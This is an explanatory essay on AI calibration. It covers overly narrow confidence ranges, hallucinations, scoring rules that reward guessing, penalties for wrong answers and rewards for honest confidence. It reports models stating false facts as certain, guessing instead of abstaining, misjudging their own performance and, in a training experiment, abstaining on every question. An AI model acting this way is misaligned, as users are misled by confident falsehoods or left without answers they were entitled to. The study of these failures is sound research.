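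The models recommended saving less when prompted by people who had never used AI for financial advice. Simulated savers who followed that advice had almost $100,000, or about 6%, less at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to experienced users. Choukhmane attributes part of such differences to what people choose to bring up. For example, women used words like "family" and "grocery" more often, while men used words like "crypto" and "growth". Real people don't follow advice as faithfully as the simulated savers did, but the comparison suggests that a model's advice depends partly on which facts its users mention, and inexperienced users are the least likely to know which ones matter.

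### What a clarifying question is worth

Asking is the obvious remedy for a missing fact, but it takes the user's time, so a model shouldn't ask about everything. A question is worth asking when

chance that the reply changes the advice × loss avoided > cost of asking

If one in fifty people who ask about a large pension payment has made a withdrawal that lowers their tax limit, asking about withdrawals would save an average of 0.02 × £17,500 = £350 per person for a payment like the one above, and would take a few seconds of typing. Asking which pension provider the saver prefers would save nothing, because the tax limit is the same for every provider.

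Asking for the missing facts is difficult. In this calculation, the right question depends on knowing that withdrawals can lower the limit, so a model needs much of the same expertise to ask it as to give the right answer. A careful adviser might also have a dozen such questions about income, debts, dependants and other pensions. Users may abandon a long questionnaire, or may not want to give a chatbot that much personal information.

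Often the model can avoid the delay by giving a conditional answer: "You can pay in up to £60,000, but if you've already taken taxable money from a pension, your limit may be only £10,000." The saver gets a useful reply immediately and learns which fact to check. This works well with one or two missing facts. With five yes-or-no facts there could be 32 cases, so it would be better to ask.

Users can also supply the facts in an organised way from the start. A bank or pension provider could give customers a short form for this, or use records it already holds.

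Models and advisers can disagree even when they have complete facts about a client. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which nine models and 190 professional advisers assessed the same ten fictional clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. The researchers estimate that this caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested, although advisers' fees would offset much of the difference. Missing client information doesn't explain the gap, because the models and advisers had the same information. Part of the problem is that the best portfolio depends on future returns, which neither the client nor the adviser knows. A model can only estimate those returns and say how uncertain the estimate is.

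## Estimates: ranges that are too narrow

When nobody can know a figure exactly, the most useful answer is a range with a stated level of confidence. For a new roof, that might be "between $9,000 and $16,000, with 90% confidence", and the homeowner could then set aside $16,000. This works only if the range is wide enough. Language models usually give ranges that are too narrow, so their coverage (the share of ranges that contain the true value) is well below the stated confidence.

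### Questions about orders of magnitude

"How many pennies would it take to cover the state of Pennsylvania?" is a Fermi question. Anyone can estimate the answer by dividing the state's area by a penny's, and the aim is to get the right power of ten. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 such questions, taken from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. It used 500 questions to work out a correction and the other 500 for testing. Models had to give each range as two whole-number powers of ten, so "3 to 5" means from 1,000 to 100,000.

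The researchers tested three small commercial models, all of them now old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (Grok-3-mini in the paper's text, but Grok 4 Fast in its results). When asked for 99% confidence, the models gave ranges that contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. Asking for more confidence made almost no difference, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show:

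| Confidence requested | Coverage of the stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

If uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 99% range has to be about 57% wider than a 90% range. GPT-4o-mini can't have widened its ranges nearly enough, although having to use whole powers of ten may have hidden some small adjustments.

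The right-hand column uses the model's token probabilities instead of the range it wrote. The researchers took the probability the model gave each whole number as its next token, and collected the most likely numbers until their combined probability passed the target. Coverage rose by 22 to 30 percentage points, so the token probabilities reflected a good deal of uncertainty that was missing from the written range.

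Errors in the answer key may account for some of the misses. For example, the key lists 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but the state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.85 square centimetres, so the answer should be roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. However, such errors would have to affect about a third of the questions to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

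### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is a poor target, because a range from zero to infinity always contains the truth. The Winkler score, which dates from 1972, also takes width into account:

score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

Here α is the accepted chance of a miss, which is 0.01 for a 99% range. Lower scores are better. Suppose the answer is 10⁸, written as its exponent, 8. A 99% range from 3 to 5 has a width of 2 and misses by 3, so it scores 2 + 200 × 3 = 602. A 99% range from 1 to 9 contains the answer, so it scores only its width, 8. At 90% confidence, the narrow range would score 2 + 20 × 3 = 62, because the penalty for the same miss is smaller when the stated confidence is lower.

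Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. Raising the upper end of a range by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, but removes 2 ÷ α from it if the true value lies beyond the new end. Widening therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of that is above α ÷ 2. For a 99% range, the best upper end is the point that the true value has a 0.5% chance of exceeding, and the same reasoning fixes the lower end.

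GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges averaged a score of 238. Nearly all of that must come from misses, because each unit of width adds only 1. With 36% of the answers outside the ranges, the average miss works out to roughly three powers of ten, although a few enormous misses could account for much of that average.

At 90% confidence, the ranges built from token probabilities contained the answer more often than the stated ranges but scored worse (33.3 compared with 27.9), because the penalty for their extra width outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. At 99%, where the score penalizes misses more heavily, they scored better (191 compared with 238).

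### Why asking for more confidence changes so little

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model works from only part of what it has learned. Their "perception tunnel" hypothesis assumes that the model could in principle form a full distribution of possible answers, but that each time someone asks the question, it uses one continuous slice of this distribution as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a "99%" range holds only 0.99 × 0.65, or about 64%, and a "90%" range holds 0.90 × 0.65, or about 59%. Coverage would stay near 65% however much confidence the user asked for, as it roughly did for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers devised the hypothesis to explain that pattern, so the match is only weak evidence for it.

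Asking the same question many times would test the hypothesis better. If it is right, the slice starts at a different point each time, so the ranges should shift. Epstein and colleagues prove that the full range can then be recovered without knowing the size of the slice. A combined 99% range runs from the value that only 0.5% of the lower ends fall below to the value that only 0.5% of the upper ends exceed. With several hundred repeats per question, these combined ranges should contain the truth about 99% of the time, provided the model's full distribution is sound. If the model gives nearly the same range every time, the hypothesis is wrong. The researchers didn't run this test, and they dropped a related method because it needed so many repeated answers.

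*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows how to estimate the spread of a model's numerical answers from its internal activity, without generating the answers one by one. Researchers may be able to investigate with less computation by comparing that spread with the range the model states.

Epstein and colleagues also describe how written reasoning could narrow a range. To estimate the weight of all the ants on Earth, a model might multiply the number of ants by the weight of one. Suppose the number could be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, and the weight of one ant by a factor of 3. If the two errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 13. But once the model has written down a number of ants, it generates the range from text that includes that number. If it then treats the number as known, the range leaves out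 the other numbers it could have written and shrinks to a factor of 3, which reflects only the uncertainty in the weight of one ant.

### Newer models

Larger and newer models do better, but their ranges are often still too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. They calculated the true values from survey data so that models couldn't recall a published figure. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

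Some of the questions may have been unfair. One was about the percentage of people from Germany who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", which nobody can answer without knowing the researchers' cutoff. The questions about percentages in a US health survey are better evidence of the models' errors. The models' median estimate on these was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. A narrow range around an estimate that low will nearly always miss the true value.

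*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found higher coverage on 1,000 questions about numbers that appeared in later news, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of earlier articles. None of the 11 models reached the 90% target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company.

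Unlike GPT-4o-mini, the three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, but not by enough. Naming a level also helped. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% range and 68% when it left the level open. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

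The evidence on extra reasoning is mixed. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% with more reasoning effort, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Their models had to answer from memory, while Qin and Andriushchenko supplied background information with each question in this comparison. Extra reasoning probably helps more when the model has such information to work with. But web search isn't a reliable substitute for supplying it. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, web search made the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro significantly worse.

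Results for the latest models vary a great deal with the task. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models as data analysts, and asked them for 95% ranges for the effect of one thing on another. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was only 46%, although its ranges were just somewhat too narrow and each run included few such questions. The same model did much better in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test for agents that run their own experiments. Some of the tasks contained a trap, and others were ordinary tasks for comparison:

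| Model | Coverage on ordinary tasks | Coverage on the model's worst type of trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88% | 8% |

Fable and Astra achieved this without giving enormous ranges. Their interval scores, which penalise width as well as misses, were far better than Opus 5.5's on the traps where it did badly. Even the older and smaller models mostly gave wide enough ranges on ordinary tasks. Their ranges were more often too narrow on the traps, presumably because a model can't allow for a problem it hasn't detected. Astra's coverage was much lower in *CausalDS*, but the two tests differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why. One possible reason is that an agent running experiments can collect more data when its estimate is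 uncertain.

### Hard questions and the model's own answers

Researchers can also fix the width of a range and ask the model how confident it is that the answer falls within it. LifeEval, a life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, used this method. The models were overconfident when the range was narrow and underconfident when it was wide, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues think that models, like people, adjust their confidence for difficulty, but not by enough. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence figure wouldn't solve this, because confidence on easy questions is already too low. OpenAI's o3, for instance, answered 98% of one set of reading-comprehension questions correctly, but its average confidence was only 76%.

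The US life tables are public, so some models may have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues found clear signs of specific table values in 22% of the answers. The hard-easy pattern remained when they kept only the answers with no such signs. Reasoning models' stated confidence followed the real probability much more closely than ordinary chat models' did, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. But three of the five reasoning models clearly used the tables in at least half of their answers, so memory may explain part of their advantage.

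Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that open models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in identical answers from a user. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. When asked for its confidence as a percentage, it averaged 11 points higher for answers presented as its own. The researchers recommend putting the answer in the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. A homeowner could open a new chat and write, "Someone estimated that my roof will cost $12,000 to $14,000. How likely is that to be right?"

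This reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The researchers asked the open models for their confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. They added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and 135–243% when they appeared as the user's. The experiments covered factual and mathematical questions, so it's unclear how well the method would work for ranges.

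Models may also be unreliable when asked how well they did on a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which people and chatbots estimated their own scores before and after various tasks. People tended to lower their estimates afterwards, but the chatbots didn't. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. These were older models, and ChatGPT-4 did about as well as people on the same sketches.

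### Averaging repeated estimates

Averaging many people's estimates often works well, because some people guess too high and others too low. It would be convenient if asking one model thirty times worked the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 open models, which gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions. They measured errors in powers of ten and divided each error into three parts:

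error = the model's overall bias + its additional error on that question + variation between attempts

Averaging reduces only the variation between attempts. Suppose the truth is 10⁸, and five attempts give exponents of 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2. The average exponent is 6.0, which gives an estimate of 10⁶. That is too low by a factor of 100, about the same error as a typical single attempt.

The models behaved much like this. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in errors came from the part that all its attempts at a question shared. If ρ is that share, N answers are worth

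N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 30 answers and a ρ of 0.906, this gives 30 ÷ 27.3 = 1.1, so the other 29 answers add almost nothing. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the typical model switched from one to the other at around two million. Combining five models of similar accuracy in one team reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of the models, but the mixed team was no better than the best of the five. Raising the randomness of the answers changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

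Fortuna and Bertalanič also had copies of the same model discuss their answers. After two rounds of revision, disagreement had fallen by 93%, but the shared error was unchanged. A user who saw five copies agree might reasonably trust the answer more, although the copies agreed because they had read one another's answers.

In another experiment, the models listed the factors in an estimate and left the multiplication to software. Their estimates got worse by about half a power of ten. Using software works well for exact calculations, but here the main problem was the choice of factors, which correct multiplication does not fix.

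These were fairly small models with reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to leading models. Averaging can also help when a model's attempts vary more. It reduced gpt-oss-20b's error by 22% on guesses of how many objects were in a container, though that test had only 15 questions.

The results don't settle the perception-tunnel hypothesis either, even though some of the questions came from the same Science Olympiad collection as FermiEval. If the slice holds 65% of the distribution, its middle can move only between about the 33rd and 67th percentiles, while its lower end can be anywhere from the bottom to the 35th. Single estimates could therefore stay close together even if the ends of the ranges moved a lot, so a proper test needs several ranges for each question.

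### Widening ranges by past errors

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, its past errors show how much to widen them. Conformal adjustment does this in a way that guarantees the coverage under one main assumption. It needs a set of calibration questions with known answers. Here is an invented example with nine questions and a target of 80%, again using powers of ten:

| Stated range | True answer | Distance outside the range |
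|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 to 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 6 to 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 to 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 to 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 9 | 3 |

A negative distance means that the answer was inside the range, by that distance from the nearer end. Six of the nine ranges contain the answer, so coverage is 67%. The adjustment has three steps:

1. Sort the distances from smallest to largest, as in the table.
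2. Multiply the target by the number of questions plus one, and round up if necessary. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the distance in that position and move both ends of every new range outwards by that amount. The eighth distance is 2, so a new range of 4 to 6 becomes 2 to 8.

The guarantee assumes that the new question is like the other nine. Its distance is then equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten are sorted, so there is at least an 80% chance that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest of the original nine. In that case, the widened range contains the answer. The method doesn't depend on why the model was overconfident, but higher targets need more questions, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

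FermiEval's 500 calibration questions were plenty for the adjustment, which brought coverage close to the target for all three models. At the 99% target, the adjustment reduced the average Winkler score by 59% across the models. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone (from 238 to 109).

Widening the ranges makes them much less informative. In the example, "10,000 to 1 million" becomes "100 to 100 million", which may accurately reflect how little the model knows but is too wide for setting a budget. The simple version also widens every range by the same amount, whether the question is easy or hard. Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width, which suited their mixture of percentages and salaries. It brought coverage near the 95% target for most combinations of model, setting and dataset.

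The assumption that new questions resemble the calibration questions is harder to satisfy. A company that asks a model for hundreds of similar delivery times can collect the true values and keep its adjustment up to date. Somebody who asks about one roof has no such record, and an adjustment based on questions about pennies in Pennsylvania isn't guaranteed to work for roofs. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all questions, so coverage can be 95% overall but much lower for the hardest questions, which are often the ones people most want help with.

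### Adding a few real cases

Without a record of the model's past answers, a user can still combine its estimate with a little real data. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked models for a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics on pay, company funding and health. They compared these distributions with what one could learn from a few real cases, such as five patients or five job advertisements, and found that the models' estimates were about as informative as five cases.

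The models' confidence was generally too high for estimates of company funding and too low for estimates of pay, and in both areas it did not reliably indicate which estimates were more accurate. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

Combining the two sources worked better. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers started from the model's distribution and updated it with five real cases. The combined estimate was closer to the truth than the five cases alone for about 70% of the statistics in each subject. With thirty cases, adding the model's distribution still helped for company funding, where the combined estimate was closer for 82% of the statistics, but made no difference for health, where it was closer for 50%.

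These were older models, and roofs weren't among the subjects. Still, a homeowner with a model's estimate would do well to get a few quotes from local roofers. The quotes also reflect information the model may not have, such as the state of the timber under the tiles.

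## Test scores that make a wrong guess free

When a language model doesn't know an answer, it often makes one up instead of abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

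Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, offer two explanations for them. The first is that learning to imitate text produces some false statements even if all the text is true. The second is that the usual tests reward models for guessing instead of admitting ignorance. Only the second supports the idea that models are unreliable because they aren't penalized for mistakes.

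### Why learning from text produces errors

It might seem that a model trained only on true statements would make only true statements. Kalai and colleagues show why it wouldn't by comparing writing an answer with an easier task, sorting answers into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting. Take the probability that the model gives an answer, and label the answer valid if that probability is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. To test the sorting, draw half the examples from valid answers and half at random from the errors. The researchers prove that

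share of errors in writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes in sorting − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the cut-off and how often those answers occur. It is a weak measure of miscalibration and is usually small after pre-training.

Suppose a model has no information about somebody's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 dates are wrong, the cut-off is 1/364, and the model labels every date invalid because 1/365 is below it. That label is wrong only for the true date, but the true date makes up half the test, so the sorting error is 50%. δ is zero, and the formula gives a writing error of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual chance of writing a wrong date is 364/365, which is almost the same.

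This model's probabilities correctly reflect that any date it gives would be a guess, but its reply still states one date as plainly as a known fact. A base model can therefore be well calibrated and still produce many false statements.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate that number from the facts that appear only once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a few small terms, so with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the minimum would be about 18%. For capital cities,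 which appear many times, the minimum is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and errors can be common even where that minimum is low. It should be low for references, because most books and articles are mentioned several times online, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

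Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the patterns of text in general rather than to generating it token by token, and they point out that people also speak one word at a time. Pre-training does penalise a model whenever it gives the actual next token a low probability, but the model still makes poor predictions because the information it would need isn't there.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, whereas some writers have concluded that they are inevitable in general. Someone could avoid them by building a system that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also makes the argument that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

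### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average even when p is 1%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, rates replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Judging by its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release, so models tend to keep habits that raise the scores.

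A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* the next year. For this version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. They asked the questions once without further instructions and once with an instruction to guess if unsure:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
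|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but was wrong nearly four times as often. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten was right.

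This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they caused o4-mini to guess. GPT-5-mini came from the same company and was ranked on much the same leaderboards, yet it declined most of the questions. A developer can evidently train a model to decline questions, although this lowers its accuracy score.

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models with web search will not make the problem disappear, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Whenever a search finds nothing useful, a test that grades answers only as right or wrong still rewards a guess.

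### Charging for mistakes

The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a model should answer only when it is more than t confident. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is zero when p equals t, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

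Some exams for people penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question. Otherwise, a model that guesses readily scores better when the penalty is low, one that often declines to answer scores better when it is high, and neither can adjust. They also recommend adding penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test has less influence.

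To see how scoring affects a safety measure, they tried a simple one on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The error rates below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
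| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but anyone choosing by accuracy alone would reject it for all four models. When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the instructions were always to guess, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which partly explains the improvement there.

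Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so these tests differ from everyday use. A more basic problem is that a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but no way to judge when it should. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a similar rule. At t = 0.75, a model that is 90% confident will answer and expect to gain 0.6 points. If it actually has a 60% chance of being right, it will lose 0.6 points on average.

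The four leading models were overconfident in this way. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no check, they all averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Whether models respond to stated stakes

The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but other experiments found a weaker response. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asked them to score as high as possible. Most of the work used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

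On graduate-level science questions with four options, these three models generally refused more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best policy was to refuse every question, but the models refused only between 6% and 42%. In settings where even a random guess would have gained points on average, they still refused a few questions.

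The researchers read 100 of the models' explanations, and only four calculated the expected score. In one of the others, the model gave its confidence as 95% but wrote that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a gain of 1. Answering would have earned an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points.

The models did much better at pure gambles, such as choosing one of four boxes when only one held a prize. In these gambles, 95 of 100 explanations used the expected score, and the models refused 93% to 99% of the time in the extreme setting. They could calculate the expected score but rarely did so while also working on a science question.

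Separating the tasks helped. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers asked a model for an answer, then asked in a new request how confident it was, and then asked whether to submit the answer under the stated scoring. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, the average score of six models on the science questions improved from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the zero a model would get by refusing every question. Putting all three steps into one request made almost no difference.

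In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical and science questions. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 1 to 100 points, but the models hardly responded to it. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With one point for a right answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that got 90% right and 10% wrong would average 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question.

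This is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* experiment, where the models clearly abstained more at higher thresholds. The questions may explain part of the difference, because SimpleQA questions cover isolated facts, and a model may recognise an unfamiliar fact more easily than an error in its own working. The models and the wording of the instructions also differed.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

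If every wrong answer gets the same penalty, a wrong medicine dose counts the same as a slip in an algebra exercise. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to set a separate penalty for each question. They collected 15,000 questions, half of them unanswerable because of missing information or a false premise. Language models compared the questions four at a time and picked those where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. The researchers turned these choices into a penalty, L, for each question, and had people check a selection.

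A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, and a mistake loses L. Refusing an answerable question loses 2 points, because the user still has to get the answer somewhere else. For an answerable question, it is therefore best to answer when

p ≥ (L − 2) ÷ (1 + L)

If a mistake loses 8 points, the threshold is 6/9, or 67%. It would be 8/9, or 89%, if needless refusals carried no penalty. A scheme that gives zero points for every abstention doesn't fully account for the downside of excessive caution.

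Lei and colleagues tested 20 recent models. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1, and these results show how far it can depart from accuracy:

| Model | Right, answerable questions | Refused, unanswerable questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| MiMo V2.5, reasoning off | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
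| MiMo V2.5, reasoning on | 73.7% | 57.6% | 0.691 |

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5, but it also answered more questions that it should have refused, and its overall score was slightly lower. Switching reasoning on made all four models in another comparison more accurate and less likely to refuse, but the effect on the overall score varied. GPT-5.6 Luna's score, for example, improved from 0.699 to 0.732.

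Half the questions called for a refusal, probably a much larger share than in ordinary use, so the test favours cautious models. The costs are also based mainly on language models' judgements. Still, the results suggest that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at deciding when to answer.

### Training models to hesitate

A penalty in a question is only information for the model to use or ignore, while a penalty in training changes the model itself. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed loss for a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, they got the results below. The last two columns apply a penalty of 1 or 10 points per mistake to each model's answers:

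| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the mistakes and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed three quarters of the mistakes, but the model left many problems unanswered that it could have solved. Which model is best depends on how much a mistake harms the user.

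If the penalty for a wrong answer is too large, a model can learn to never answer. A small model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 abstained every time, which guaranteed a score of zero. With a penalty of 10, the model at first abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. It later went back to solving most of those but still abstained on nearly all the hard ones, which suggests it had learned to tell the two apart.

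Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to different penalties for wrong answers by varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for one penalty each. A developer who releases one chatbot for both homework and medical questions therefore can't yet rely on users to set the right level of caution by stating a penalty.

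### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best answer with an honest probability and let the user decide. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this. If q is the stated confidence, and correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²

The squared part is the Brier score. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it gets 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1.0, it gets 1 or −1, an average of 0.20. In general, with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

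p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest, at p², when the confidence it states, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. It can then raise its expected reward only by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Under the combined reward, that answer scores zero, while an honest answer with 60% confidence averages 0.36. Some other proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, the honest answer would average about −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

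This reward is closely related to the threshold penalties. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the threshold. This is the penalty of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale. If τ is picked at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever q is above τ, then on average a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling these gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so their method in effect trains a model for every threshold at once.

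They tested it on a fairly small Qwen model. Its training questions required information from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes be uncertain. They then tried six other sets of questions:

| Questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
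| Same type as in training | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 |

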